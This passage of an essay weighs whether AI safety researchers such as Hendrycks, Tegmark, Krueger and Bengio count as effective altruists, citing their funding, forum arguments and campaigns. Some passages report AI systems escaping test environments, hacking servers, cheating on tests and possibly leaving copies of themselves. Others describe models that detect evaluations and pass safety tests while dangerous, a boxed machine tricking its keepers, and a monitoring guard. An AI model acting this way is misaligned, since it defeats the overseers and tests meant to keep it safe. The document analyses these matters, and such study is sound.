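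Two weeks before that, he had written about AI systems that were breaking out of their test environments and hacking into servers to steal data. In 2023 he had told Filan that he would be more scared the first time an AI deceived people for some purpose of its own, copied itself across the internet and covered its tracks. The 2026 break-outs matched only part of that description. He noted that the systems were trying to cheat on the tests they had been given, and that so far nobody had died. That fits the Reform expectation that bad behavior will start out limited and grow gradually, but Aaronson credited the other side, writing that this was exactly what "the rationalists were ridiculed for predicting". He had joined the rationalists fourteen months earlier, but he still called them "the rationalists" and not "we".

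## Dan Hendrycks and Max Tegmark: denying membership to the press

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, says he isn't an effective altruist, and the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark leads, says it has no affiliation with the movement. Critics respond to both denials by pointing to their donors. Hendrycks gives stronger evidence of disagreeing with effective altruists than Tegmark's institute does, but the institute has a better case that it could operate without their money.

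Hendrycks earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 2022, but he runs a nonprofit in San Francisco and holds no professorship, so he is not a university researcher in the usual sense. Tegmark is a physics professor at MIT, where his group tries to make AI systems understandable. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that also gives grants, lists him as its founder and chair.

### Hendrycks's ties to the movement

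Hendrycks went through a program run by 80,000 Hours, the careers charity. Open Philanthropy's AI Fellowship and the National Science Foundation supported his research, according to SCAI's *Dr Dan Hendrycks*, a biography for a Singapore conference on AI. Steinhardt was one of his two doctoral supervisors.

The larger sums went to his center, the Center for AI Safety. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, put Open Philanthropy's grants at around $10 million in 2024, and called the center "closely associated with Effective Altruism" because of them. FTX had given at least $6.5 million more. The center has also used the EA Forum to reach readers, posting *AISN #14*, a July 2023 issue of its newsletter, with a note that no technical background was needed.

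Hendrycks has also had backers outside the movement. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* describes him as a 2023 fellow of its AI2050 program. That same year he became safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, and he told Time that he took a $1 annual salary and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest.

In that interview he blamed the danger mainly on competition. Companies that race each other spend less time on safety, but he thought their race might be "a bit of a distraction" from the more dangerous one between armies. He gave an 80 percent chance that an international AI arms race would end in a catastrophe killing all or most of humanity. He expected to work for another 20 years at most, because by then either AI would have automated his job or everyone, including him, would be dead. On that timescale, the danger is to people alive now, as in Bowman's argument.

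Hendrycks's vocabulary is closer to that of effective altruism. His 2022 paper with Mantas Mazeika is called *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, and "x-risk" is the movement's usual abbreviation for existential risk.

### What he told reporters

The Boston Globe profiled Hendrycks in July 2023, and Bloomberg interviewed him in June 2024. Caruso, who writes about cyber warfare, used both against him. He cited the profile for the claim that effective altruism had influenced Hendrycks since his freshman year of college, and the interview as an example of Hendrycks denying that he was a member.

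A LessWrong reader objected that the linked article didn't seem to contain a disavowal, and pointed to another article that said Hendrycks was "never an EA adherent". An adherent is a believer, so a student who took career advice from 80,000 Hours but disagreed with its philosophy could truthfully say this. His critics don't quote him making the false claim that he never had anything to do with effective altruists.

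Some reporters ignored the distinction. In June 2024, the month of the Bloomberg interview, Semafor's *AI safety bill driven by fears of another Donald Trump presidency* described the center as "part of the effective altruism movement" and mentioned the millions it had received from Moskovitz. The article, about a California AI safety bill that Hendrycks backed, also emphasized his connection to Musk.

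### The argument on the EA Forum

On August 3, 2024, Caruso asked readers of the EA Forum what they thought of Hendrycks's attempts to "disassociate himself" from the movement. Caruso listed the early influence, the 80,000 Hours program, Hendrycks's fear that AI could end humanity, his choice to start a safety organization instead of joining a startup, and $13 million from Open Philanthropy and FTX. That total looks low, since Pirate Wires' figure and the FTX payments add up to about $16.5 million. Readers gave the question a score of −1.

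Caruso had good evidence for two of the five ties, the money and the network. But many people who fear AI or start nonprofits have no connection to effective altruism, and nothing on his list shows what Hendrycks believes about ethics or whether he ever accepted the label.

Hendrycks replied, posting as Dan H, and didn't dispute any item on the list. He wrote that he had found the Bay Area's effective altruists "intellectually dissatisfying" on AI risk since he started his doctorate. He said that their "ego/skill ratio" was off, that they complained too much for what they contributed, and that they deferred to one another and thought alike. He added that they had historically tended to analyze deep-learning systems from an armchair when they should have tested their ideas with experiments.

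Aaronson had a similar worry about a field without experiments, and Steinhardt had complained of overconfident claims without enough research behind them. But Steinhardt wrote in 2014 about what "we" should do better, while Hendrycks, his former student, wrote as an outsider. Hendrycks began his doctorate in about 2018, so by his own account he was dissatisfied well before FTX failed. But he gave that account six years later, when he had more reason to distance himself from effective altruism.

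He also objected on philosophical grounds, writing that he was not a "strong axiological longtermist", which roughly means someone who thinks the best option in our most important choices is the one that is best for the far future. He said he gave weight to other considerations, such as special obligations and especially what people deserve.

Suppose a doctor has one dose of an antidote and two poisoned patients who would benefit equally from it. If one is her daughter, she has a special obligation to save her daughter. If both are strangers, but one poisoned the other and then swallowed some of the poison by accident, the victim deserves the dose more. Someone who cared only about well-being, and counted everyone's equally, would have no direct reason to prefer either patient in either case. Hendrycks therefore doesn't think impartial well-being, MacAskill's tentative understanding of the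 good, settles what people ought to do.

Hendrycks objects to the strong version of longtermism, but a person can reject that version and still think future people matter a great deal. Caruso noticed this and asked whether it would be fair to call Hendrycks a weaker kind of longtermist. He apparently didn't answer in the thread.

Hendrycks explained why he had so many ties to people he disagreed with. He wrote that the Bay Area's effective altruists had long been "the only game in town on AI risk", and ended, "I do hope AI safety outgrows EA."

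One reader replied that he was mistaking a small, like-minded group in one place for the whole movement. The reader added that many effective altruists elsewhere shared his complaints, and that nobody had to live in the Bay Area, accept strong longtermism or deny special obligations to count as one.

The reader is right about the doctrine. Berkey defends effective altruism without accepting longtermism. Someone who puts her own children first can still use evidence to choose where to send the money she sets aside for strangers, and many effective altruists do. So Hendrycks's ethics don't rule him out as an effective altruist. The reply is less convincing about effective altruism as a social network. A reporter who asks an AI researcher in San Francisco whether he is an effective altruist probably means the people who fund and discuss work on AI risk, rather than people who compare malaria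 charities. Many of those people belong to the group Hendrycks was complaining about.

Another reader thought that Hendrycks didn't need to have the movement's doctrine right. Nobody has the authority to decide who is an effective altruist, so the reader compared the label to a social identity, which people can take up or refuse. People often refuse one because they dislike some part of the group, even a small one. The reader also guessed that the typical established safety researcher gains nothing by publicly identifying as an effective altruist, and so has no reason to if she has serious reservations.

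If this is right, Hendrycks can decline the label whether or not he has described the movement fairly. But it has no bearing on the money, the network, the doctrine or the vocabulary. It also makes his refusal weak evidence of his beliefs, just as Aaronson's years of refusing the rationalist label were weak evidence of his.

A third reader challenged Hendrycks on the science. Hendrycks had linked to a paper to support his complaint about armchair reasoning, but this reader thought it mostly counted against experimenters like him. As the reader understood it, the paper showed that the safety benchmarks these experimenters had built weren't helping much with alignment, because the experimenters had measured something vaguely related without first working out what a better score would mean. Both could be right, since a field can run too few experiments and also run the wrong ones. Their argument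 was about how to do alignment research, and Hendrycks would have had little reason to start it if he only wanted to look independent.

By the end of the thread, even Caruso had qualified his view of the field, writing that he had met many AI safety scientists who had nothing to do with effective altruism, longtermism or predictions of doom. He thought their lack of open letters and billionaire donors created an "illusion" that people trained by the movement dominated the subject.

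### Can a denial be false?

When the same question appeared on LessWrong, readers argued about whether Hendrycks could be wrong about his own membership. One said that he too had taken money from EA organizations and gone to EA conferences without being "an EA". He thought Hendrycks was probably being honest but might also be choosing words that sounded better. Another thought that people who want to distance themselves from a group should be left alone, because guilt by association is "terrible".

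A third reader disagreed, arguing that belonging to a group is partly a fact about a person's past. He imagined a Supreme Court nominee who denies ever belonging to an anti-abortion group, but turns out to have done free legal work for a similar group, founded an organization funded mostly by its allies, and attended their summits. We would say the nominee was lying, whatever we thought about abortion.

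This is a good objection to the idea that membership is entirely up to the person, but it fits Hendrycks less well. Groups like the nominee's exist to promote one belief, so working for them for years is strong evidence of sharing it. Effective altruists, however, often fund people for what they can do. Open Philanthropy backed Russell's center partly because he was a respected academic from outside the movement. A researcher can honestly take such a grant and do the work while rejecting the donor's philosophy.

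The nominee also makes a claim about the past, which other people can check. "I don't call myself an effective altruist" is a claim about how Hendrycks describes himself, so he is the best authority on it. He would be a much worse authority on whether effective altruists had influenced him, since people often misjudge what shaped their opinions.

Another reader defended even a slightly inaccurate denial. This reader argued that newspapers compress what people tell them so heavily that a researcher can convey about one bit of information on this subject, namely whether the audience should judge his views on AI risk by its opinion of effective altruists. If the literal truth would mislead the audience, the reader thought it more cooperative to give an answer that leaves an accurate impression.

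This seems too generous. A newspaper could easily quote "I took their money and disagree with much of their philosophy", and Bowman said something accurate in five words. If researchers bend the facts to leave what they consider the right impression, readers have less reason to believe any of their denials.

The movement's own description doesn't help much in deciding who belongs to it either. *Frequent questions & honest objections*, a page on its website, describes effective altruism as both a research field and a "practical movement of people who use that research to do good". Hendrycks might qualify if he chose his career partly on 80,000 Hours' advice. But so would someone who gave $20 to a charity because GiveWell recommended it, and few people would call that donor an effective altruist on that evidence.

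### Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute

Caruso accused the founders of the Future of Life Institute of the same evasion. The institute gives the plainest denial in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, where it answers the question of whether it is a longtermist or effective-altruist organization by saying that it "is not affiliated with the Effective Altruist movement or longtermism."

The institute gives no reasons in that answer, which is about the organization and doesn't tell us what Tegmark would say about himself. Denying an affiliation with longtermism is also odd, because longtermism is a view and has no members. The institute's next answer is more informative. Asked whether it thinks about present-day issues, it lists psychological harm to children, autonomous weapons and lost jobs, and says these dangers "are no longer hypothetical".

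Tegmark's reasons for working on AI don't depend on longtermism. In *Max Tegmark*, a short profile published by the Future of Life Institute, he writes that AI will become the most powerful technology in history and will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He wants to replace neural networks that nobody understands with systems whose safety he can prove, since even a superintelligence can't do the impossible.

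He was more political in a July 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). He asked Wiblin to imagine his least favorite political leader in charge of the company with the best AI, and then gradually in charge of the planet. He compared technology companies to tobacco companies, which had grown rich enough to capture the governments that were supposed to regulate them. He proposed keeping the power of AI in the hands of people generally, and said that knowing how to train a neural network gave nobody special insight into what makes people happy.

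That interview is one of his network ties to the movement. In 2017 he gave a talk called "Effective altruism, existential risk & existential hope" at the movement's largest conference. In January 2023, two months after FTX failed, he used his EA Forum account to post a statement from the institute about a grant proposal it had rejected. The statement described the institute's work as reducing "global catastrophic and existential risks". He evidently still wanted the good opinion of the movement's members.

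Since then Tegmark has fallen out with part of the AI safety community over policy. His *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* (2025) divides the community into two camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, as safely as possible. People in Camp B, including Tegmark, think nobody should race to build it and want binding safety standards like those for medicines. He had invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign a 2025 statement against the race, and none did.

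Tegmark's post isn't about effective altruism, but a user who shared it on the EA Forum concluded "with dismay" that most of the movement was in Camp A. For that reason, he no longer thought of himself as an effective altruist. Another user answered with a poll of forum readers. Of 39 votes, 13 percent were for never building AGI, 26 percent for pausing now and 21 percent for pausing after some trigger, so about 60 percent favored stopping in some form. Only 5 percent were for speeding up, in a safe American lab. The first user replied that the people with the money and power hadn't voted.

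The poll shows that plenty of people on the EA Forum would side with Tegmark, although its 39 volunteers can't be taken to represent the movement. His policy is therefore poor evidence that he is outside the movement, but it probably puts him at odds with effective altruists who work at or invest in AI companies.

### Who pays the institute

Elon Musk funded the institute's first grant program with $10 million in 2015. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. InfluenceWatch also lists money from Founders Pledge, which it calls an effective-altruism group. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.9 million, or about 0.3 percent of Buterin's gift.

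The Future of Life Institute argues that Buterin's gift made it independent. The gift came without conditions, part of it serves as an endowment, and Buterin has no role in decisions. The accounts support this. In the 2024 version of its *Finances*, the institute reported spending about $17 million and receiving $85,000 from individual and new donors, about 0.5% of its spending. A current donor who threatened to stop giving would have had little leverage. In 2025 the institute's spending rose to $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants, and the endowment again covered the gap.

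One donor to the Future of Life Institute does have a say in its positions. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has sat on its board from the start. In 2024 the institute named him as the exception to its rule that donors don't influence its positions. In the current version of *Finances*, the institute says he is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. The arrangement seems unchanged, but the new wording makes it sound more ordinary.

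The institute now also says that it refuses money from governments and from any AI company, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. Critics connect Anthropic with effective altruism more often than any other company, so this policy does distance the institute from the movement, even if the institute started with Musk's own money.

Critics don't accept that Buterin and Tallinn are outsiders. Fortune (2025) reports that the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt traces much of the money behind groups calling for strict AI regulation to a few donors "in the Effective Altruism movement". She counts both men among them, along with Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, used her research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured.

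If Weiss-Blatt is right, most of the institute's money came from an effective altruist, Buterin. But we would first have to know what makes Buterin an effective altruist, which is the same dispute about a donor instead of a researcher. His donation to the institute can't be the evidence, because that would make the argument circular.

| Tie | Hendrycks | Tegmark and his institute |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the label | Refuses it | The institute denies any affiliation |
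| Sharing the ethical doctrine | Rejects strong longtermism and gives weight to special obligations and desert | The institute disclaims longtermism, and Tegmark's stated reasons don't need it |
| Taking the money | Yes, more than $10 million for his center | A little from Open Philanthropy, and far more from Buterin, whose own status critics dispute |
| Belonging to the network | Yes, through 80,000 Hours and the EA Forum, though he dislikes the Bay Area group | Partly: a conference talk, a podcast and forum posts |
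| Using the vocabulary | Yes | Yes |

Hendrycks explains where he disagrees with effective altruists, but his center has relied on their money. Tegmark's institute explains why its donors can't control it, but that would be true even if all its staff were effective altruists.

The dispute over Buterin also affects university researchers who take the institute's grants, because whether a critic can count those grants as EA funding depends on it. It probably doesn't affect Russell's $340,000, which he had by 2016, five years before Buterin's gift.

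## David Krueger and Yoshua Bengio: an early insider and a late arrival in Montreal

David Krueger and Yoshua Bengio, two computer scientists in Montreal, warn that AI could drive humanity extinct and campaign publicly to prevent it. Krueger went into AI because he already feared this. Bengio, one of his supervisors, argued against him in 2015 and changed his mind only in 2023. Neither seems to have said publicly whether he is an effective altruist. Krueger came closest in a 2023 footnote, where he sorted people in AI safety into three communities and put EA in a different one from academics like himself.

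### How Krueger came to AI

Krueger describes his route into the field in *Diary of a Doomer* (2026). At Reed College, where he started in 2007, a fan of transhumanism convinced him that creating AI would be the most important event in human history. He assumed it was probably at least a century away. In late 2012, he watched an online course on neural networks by Geoffrey Hinton, who showed a program that wrote text one character at a time. Most of the text rambled, but the program also made up plausible new words. Krueger cut his estimate to a couple of decades and decided that he had to join a deep-learning lab. As far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely out of fear of human extinction.

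Krueger's fear started with society more than with machines. Economists such as Keynes had expected people to be working 15-hour weeks by now, but instead there were famines and climate change, which nobody wanted. Krueger blamed competition, which he thought made people spend money on status symbols "instead of saving lives". Singer makes a similar complaint in his famine essay but concludes that individuals should give more, whereas Krueger concluded that competition might drive people to replace themselves with AI, bit by bit. He also knew that people in obscure parts of the internet were predicting an AI takeover. He thought their arguments were pretty good, but they never quite convinced him that a superintelligent machine would necessarily want to take over, and he found it easier to believe that someone would recklessly build one that did.

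When David Krueger began his master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry about AI, but they mostly hadn't thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, Krueger answered that it would probably "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

### The argument with Bengio

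Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put the subject in the newspapers, and Bengio went on Radio Canada to play it down. He sent his research group's mailing list the interview and an article criticizing the Future of Life Institute's first big open letter. Krueger replied that he agreed more with the alarmists, "although certainly not entirely". He thought the research agenda published with the letter lacked urgency, probably because its authors wanted wide support. He considered political change an even bigger priority than research, since countries and companies would profit from more powerful AI long before they had to face its risks.

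The thread ran to 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger recalls that in discussions around that time, Bengio argued that whales have bigger brains than humans without being superintelligent. This is a fair reply to the view that brain size settles the matter, which few people worried about AI hold. The account is Krueger's alone, written more than ten years later, after Bengio had come to share his position. He reprints his own email at length but gives little of what Bengio said.

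In the same email, Krueger recommended a set of interviews with AI researchers that he said he had recently found on LessWrong's wiki. So by then he was reading the rationalists and citing them to a professor who thought the public worry came from too much science fiction.

### Forums and a grant

Krueger later became a regular on LessWrong, first under the name capybaralet. In December 2021 he asked there whether "gears-level", a favorite rationalist term for understanding how the parts of something work, was just a synonym for "mechanistic".

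Krueger's LessWrong page showed 2,176 points of "karma", the score a contributor gets from other users' votes. On the EA Forum he had 105 points, one post and ten comments. In one comment he called for a far deeper investigation of a proposal to make EA funding decisions collectively. Under the proposal, experts and randomly chosen effective altruists would debate in public and then vote, starting with small amounts of money. The comment could have come from a member who wanted to reform the movement or from an outsider who thought its donors had too much power.

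He was also formerly affiliated with the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, according to a copy of his Twitter profile on Upcarta.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants on behalf of EA donors, gave $200,000 for computing resources when Krueger set up his alignment group at Cambridge. ARM Fund's *Grants* lists this grant and $12,321 for Alan Chan of Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded, to spend four months working with academics in Cambridge. Krueger's group opened in about 2021, eight years after he joined a deep-learning lab because he was worried about extinction, so the grant can't explain why he entered the field, though it may have affected what his students could study.

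In the Future of Life Institute's *David Krueger*, a short profile from his Cambridge years, Krueger says he got into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, particularly existential risk, and that he considers the problem "an ethical priority". He doesn't specify an ethical theory, and his concern, like Russell's, doesn't depend on a particular one.

### Criticism in both directions

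Krueger told Transformer that academics had long regarded alignment as "very fringe". But in Trazzi's podcast interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia, Coordination and Testing Intuitions* (2023), he said that people in machine learning and people in the existential-safety community failed to appreciate each other's perspective.

This mattered to him partly because he didn't think anyone would ever solve alignment outright. Researchers could keep improving their methods, but he didn't expect them to meet the very high standard for existential safety. He thought people would at some point have to agree not to build or deploy certain systems, and that the "die hard people" who were already convinced could not bring that about alone. He therefore wanted other academics on board for political as well as scientific reasons.

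Krueger also disagreed with a classic LessWrong story in which people keep a superintelligent machine in isolation and let it answer perhaps one yes-or-no question a day. The machine studies tiny rounding errors in its own hardware, works out from them what the outside world is like, and finds a way to trick its keepers. Krueger's intuition was that this wouldn't happen, but he thought researchers should test how much a system can infer from very limited data rather than rely on anyone's intuition, including his own.

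In March 2023 Krueger took his complaint to LessWrong itself, in a post called "Publish or Perish". He condensed several conversations with people working on AI safety outside academia. When he urged them to submit their work to machine-learning conferences, they answered that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they replied that they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that nobody had the time or wanted to. He suggested, half seriously, that their funders should pay them only if they produced work outsiders could read.

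He then offered what he called a cynical thought, that staying out of journals creates a "moat" because newcomers have to come to you and nobody more skilled arrives to demolish your work.

In this post's footnote on EA, Krueger wrote that there were "sort of" three AI safety communities: academics, people at companies that build big models, and the rest, of which LessWrong, its sister site the Alignment Forum, and EA were big components. He said he was criticizing the third. He described EA from outside, as something that other people in AI safety belonged to, but he didn't deny being a member. A professor can belong to two communities at once, and Krueger posted on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, and the EA Forum.

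In the replies, one commenter, who had spent two years on alignment without submitting a paper, argued that preparing work for conferences could cut some people's research output by half or more by pushing them toward whatever reviewers like. Others disputed the moat explanation, since anyone can read a forum post for free while many journals charge, and a researcher who only posts on a forum risks having someone else publish the idea and get the credit. They found it more plausible that writing papers is boring and that people exaggerate the downsides of boring tasks.

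The simpler explanation is probably right, but it doesn't justify the habit of not publishing. Another commenter pointed out that researchers weigh the effort of writing a paper against the benefit to themselves, when most of the benefit goes to other people. The commenter also thought that some of the unpublished work would fail peer review because it duplicated research its authors had never heard of. One sympathetic outsider asked why people who were trying to do the most good made it so hard for anybody else to use what they found.

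### "Alignment" and "safety"

In 2026 Krueger published two essays on the field's vocabulary. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he calls himself a long-time member of what people currently call "the AI (existential) safety community". He defines the community as people concerned that AI might destroy the world, a definition that includes no view about charity, impartiality or future generations.

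Krueger also admits that the community has chosen its words tactically. He thinks people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make existential risk respectable by grouping it with problems like preventing self-driving car crashes. The broader meaning caught on, so some of them needed a new term, "AI existential safety", for what they had originally meant. More recently, a researcher told Krueger that he worked on alignment, "not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier. Critics who treat a researcher's vocabulary as evidence of allegiance would therefore need to know what the terms meant when the researcher used them.

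The second essay, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, is about a mistake he thinks his own community makes, which is to assume that solving alignment would be enough. (He had been making the point since at least February 2023.) When a company calls its model aligned, he argues, it leaves at least five questions open:

| Question | Why it stays open |
|---|---|
| Can anyone tell? | Developers train models by trial and error, much as one trains a dog with treats, and can't read off what a model wants |
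| How aligned is it? | Every model misbehaves sometimes, and nobody knows how much is tolerable |
| Aligned with an instruction, or with someone's values? | A translation app only has to translate, while an agent that acts unprompted needs values close to its owner's |
| Will the methods keep working? | Companies plan to let AI build smarter AI, which may work quite differently |
| Aligned with whom? | An AI that faithfully serves a company may pursue profit at people's expense |

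Krueger calls the first of these the assurance problem and suspects that it may be much harder than alignment itself. An invented example helps explain why. Suppose a new model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous. A safe model always passes the safety test, and a dangerous one, which can often detect that it is being tested, passes 90 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80), or about 18 percent, so its developers have learned almost nothing from the test.

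The last question leads to what Krueger and his co-authors called "gradual disempowerment" in a January 2025 paper. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need people to run them. If AI makes the decisions, that reason disappears, and firms that keep humans in charge lose to firms that don't. The scenario doesn't require AI to rebel. In a December 2023 talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger (2023) gave an economic argument for expecting too little caution, saying that safety is expensive and everyone shares the benefit.

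On the EA Forum, Krueger complained that the AI safety community had ignored such structural causes and had been too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competition. He strongly disagreed with a post claiming that developers could reliably test models' capabilities, and called this kind of claim a sign of a "dangerously narrow view". So he accepts that he belongs to the community, but thinks much of it misunderstands the problem.

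### What changed Bengio's mind

Bengio heard the case for worrying about AI from his student in 2015, but it didn't persuade him. In an August 2023 blog post, he wrote that ChatGPT had changed his estimate of when machines might match people. He had expected it to take decades or even centuries, and now put it at 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He also thought he had been short-sighted to treat his research purely as a pursuit of knowledge, without considering its harmful uses. In March 2023 he had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and in May he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work.

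In this account, Bengio changed his forecast but not his ethics, since he had presumably always thought that human extinction would be bad. This supports Brennan's view that the quarrel over AI risk is mostly about facts. Häggström's worries shifted for a similar reason.

Money doesn't explain the change well either. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.4 million for AI safety research at Bengio's institute in 2017, almost six years before he came to believe in the risk of extinction from AI. The grant may have had a slower effect by paying for students who took the subject seriously and made it more familiar at the institute, but Krueger had already done that without the grant.

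A critic like Gebru could answer that when Bengio finally went looking for arguments, he found a literature that effective altruists and rationalists had been building for years. This is plausible, and it is the kind of influence she meant by a "merger". Some of his colleagues seem to have shared her unease. Bengio recalled that the most common reaction at Mila came from people worried mostly about AI's current harms, such as discrimination.

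Bengio apparently hasn't said whether he accepts the EA label or whether he is a longtermist. He rejected the label "doomer" in a 2025 TED talk, calling himself a "doer" instead. Krueger, who has been giving the same warning for a decade longer, used "doomer" in the title of his memoir.

### LawZero

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit. It started with about $30 million, and its founding donors were Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

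So LawZero has taken EA-linked money from Open Philanthropy, though the EA-linked share of its budget depends on whether one also counts the institute and Tallinn. Schmidt Sciences is the charity of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife, who had also supported work by Hendrycks and Bowman.

LawZero's main project is what Bengio calls Scientist AI. Companies are racing to build agents, which pursue goals, but Bengio wants a system that has no goals and is built only to understand the world, giving its answers as probabilities. It could serve as a guard that estimates, before an agent acts, how likely the action is to cause serious harm, and blocks it if the probability is too high. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, for example, the guard would block an action it gave a 1 in 500 chance of causing such harm. Bengio's approach differs from Russell's, which is to make a machine safer by leaving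 it unsure of what people want. The guard's reliability depends on the accuracy of its estimates, and Krueger's assurance problem applies to it too, because somebody has to establish that it really has no goals.

Bengio has also given a political reason for starting LawZero. He was convinced that AI would become much more powerful, and that without a version built to serve the public, people would face manipulation and surveillance on a scale that could endanger civilization. He hoped an international consortium would produce AI as an open and auditable public good. Gebru could agree with much of this, even if she distrusted the donors.

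Bengio also became chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit in Britain. Krueger cites its table of contents as proof that "AI safety" still covers more than extinction.

### One sentence, many signatures

Krueger initiated the best-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI, a single 22-word sentence that Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety published on May 30, 2023. Its signers, who included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, many other AI professors and the heads of the leading AI companies, agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger's colleagues had once mocked him for the same opinion, and he writes in *Diary of a Doomer* that the world's leading experts had now validated his concerns.

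Agreeing with the sentence requires thinking that AI might cause extinction, or at least a catastrophe on the scale of a pandemic or nuclear war, and that governments should treat this as urgent. The sentence contains no policy or ethical theory. Sam Altman of OpenAI signed it and went on building larger models, while Krueger now wants governments to get rid of the chips that such models need. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, signed it, and so did Hendrycks, who says he isn't an effective altruist. Another signatory was the environmentalist Bill McKibben, whose concern about global catastrophe began with climate change.

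People who signed the statement didn't necessarily agree on what it meant. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who signed it, explained on his blog within days that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged with pandemics and nuclear war among the risks worth taking seriously. The drafters got so many signatures because they left so much out, which is also why we can't infer much about a person from their signature.

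The statement is better evidence about institutions than about individuals. Open Philanthropy and FTX had both funded the nonprofit that published it, so a critic can fairly say that EA donors helped pay for the campaign. That is a reason to ask who chose the wording and arranged the publicity, but it doesn't show what Bengio thinks about future generations.

Scientists have come under suspicion before for sharing a position with a political movement. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear tests signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Communists also opposed the tests, and a US Senate subcommittee later demanded that Pauling name the people who had helped him collect the signatures, which he refused to do. Some of the signers may well have been communists, but fear of radioactive fallout was reason enough for a chemist to sign.

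### Campaigners without the label

Both men have done far more than sign a one-sentence statement. Krueger spent about six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute as one of its founding research directors, and left in early 2024. He told the interviewer Henri Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that he couldn't continue his public outreach there and that the institute's research and safety testing weren't adequate to the risk.

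He then returned to Montreal. CIFAR's *David Krueger* dates his Canada CIFAR AI Chair, part of a national AI strategy, to 2025. He therefore no longer has only EA donors to turn to for funding. Mila's *David Scott Krueger* describes his work as technical research along with "education, outreach, governance and advocacy", and lists him as a member of Russell's center and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge.

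His new nonprofit is called Evitable, as in "not inevitable". In a forum comment asking for donations, Krueger wrote that he hoped people would look back in ten years on the race to superintelligence much as they now look back on slavery. He wants enforceable international limits on AI, and thinks the simplest method would be to get rid of the giant data centers, the newest chips and the means of making them. In the spring of 2026 he appeared in Washington with Senator Bernie Sanders and blogged every day for a month. After one of OpenAI's models escaped from its test environment that summer, he demanded that the company show that the model had left no copy of itself running elsewhere. When a reader doubted that such a copy was likely, Krueger answered that likelihood wasn't the point, and that the company should have to prove with very high confidence that there was none.

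Krueger organizes people to change what governments do, which clearly makes him part of a movement. But that movement is the campaign to stop superintelligence, and people join it for different reasons. An effective altruist might compare AI with malaria and factory farming, conclude that a dollar does the most good in AI, and give it to Evitable. Krueger doesn't describe coming to the cause that way. He became frightened in 2012 and has been trying to get other people to take the danger seriously ever since. He might still be an effective altruist, since many of them presumably found their cause before they found effective altruism, but his campaigning isn't evidence that he is.

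Krueger has argued that Anthropic let much of the public, including people in AI safety, mistake its safety policy for a firm commitment. Although Anthropic has connections to EA, this criticism isn't evidence that Krueger distances himself from the movement. One can criticize those connections for the movement's own good, as Williams's 2026 complaint that EA had grown too close to the AI industry shows.

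Advocacy does change how much a scientist has to answer for. Bengio's signature on the extinction statement commits him to one sentence. As the founder of LawZero, he has to defend its research plan and its choice of donors, and Krueger has to defend a proposal to dismantle an industry. Mattila, who is skeptical of both doomsday scenarios and government power, pressed Krueger on that proposal. He asked why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous system, and how AI could take charge of a remote African village without basic technology. Krueger replied that people could also stop burning fossil fuels, but haven't because everyone profits from continuing. As for the village, he said that communities that refuse AI would become easy targets for those who use it. Mattila pointed out that many poor countries are already at an overwhelming disadvantage and that nobody has overrun them. Krueger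 thought that many of their governments were already puppets. They argued at length over two interviews, and effective altruism didn't come up.

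## What interviews, publication records and funding data show about the wider group

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of university alignment researchers whether they are effective altruists. The professors who have said the most about the movement are unusually open about themselves, so their answers can't be taken as typical. Several studies cover larger groups, but they give better evidence of how insular AI safety is than of who belongs to effective altruism. Grant records show who paid for research, but not whether the money changed anyone's views.

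### What people in the field told interviewers

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* is probably the academic work that comes closest to describing the whole group. In it, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors treat AI safety as a single "epistemic community". They studied forums and prize contests, which helps show how ideas spread but is a poor way to learn how many of the people who hold those ideas would call themselves effective altruists.

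A talk announcement from Princeton CITP, the university's technology-policy center, mentions a second project by Shazeda Ahmed's team, on how people who work on alignment do their work. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest", and that not all of them identified as effective altruists or believed in longtermism. She gave no numbers, so the share who did could be large or small.

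Ahmed also recalled meeting people from the Bay Area during fieldwork in China in 2019. They wore effective-altruism merchandise but told her that they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. She thinks many people come looking for somewhere to discuss these ideas without being stigmatized. The merchandise is decent evidence that the people she met belonged to the network, even though they didn't accept the label.

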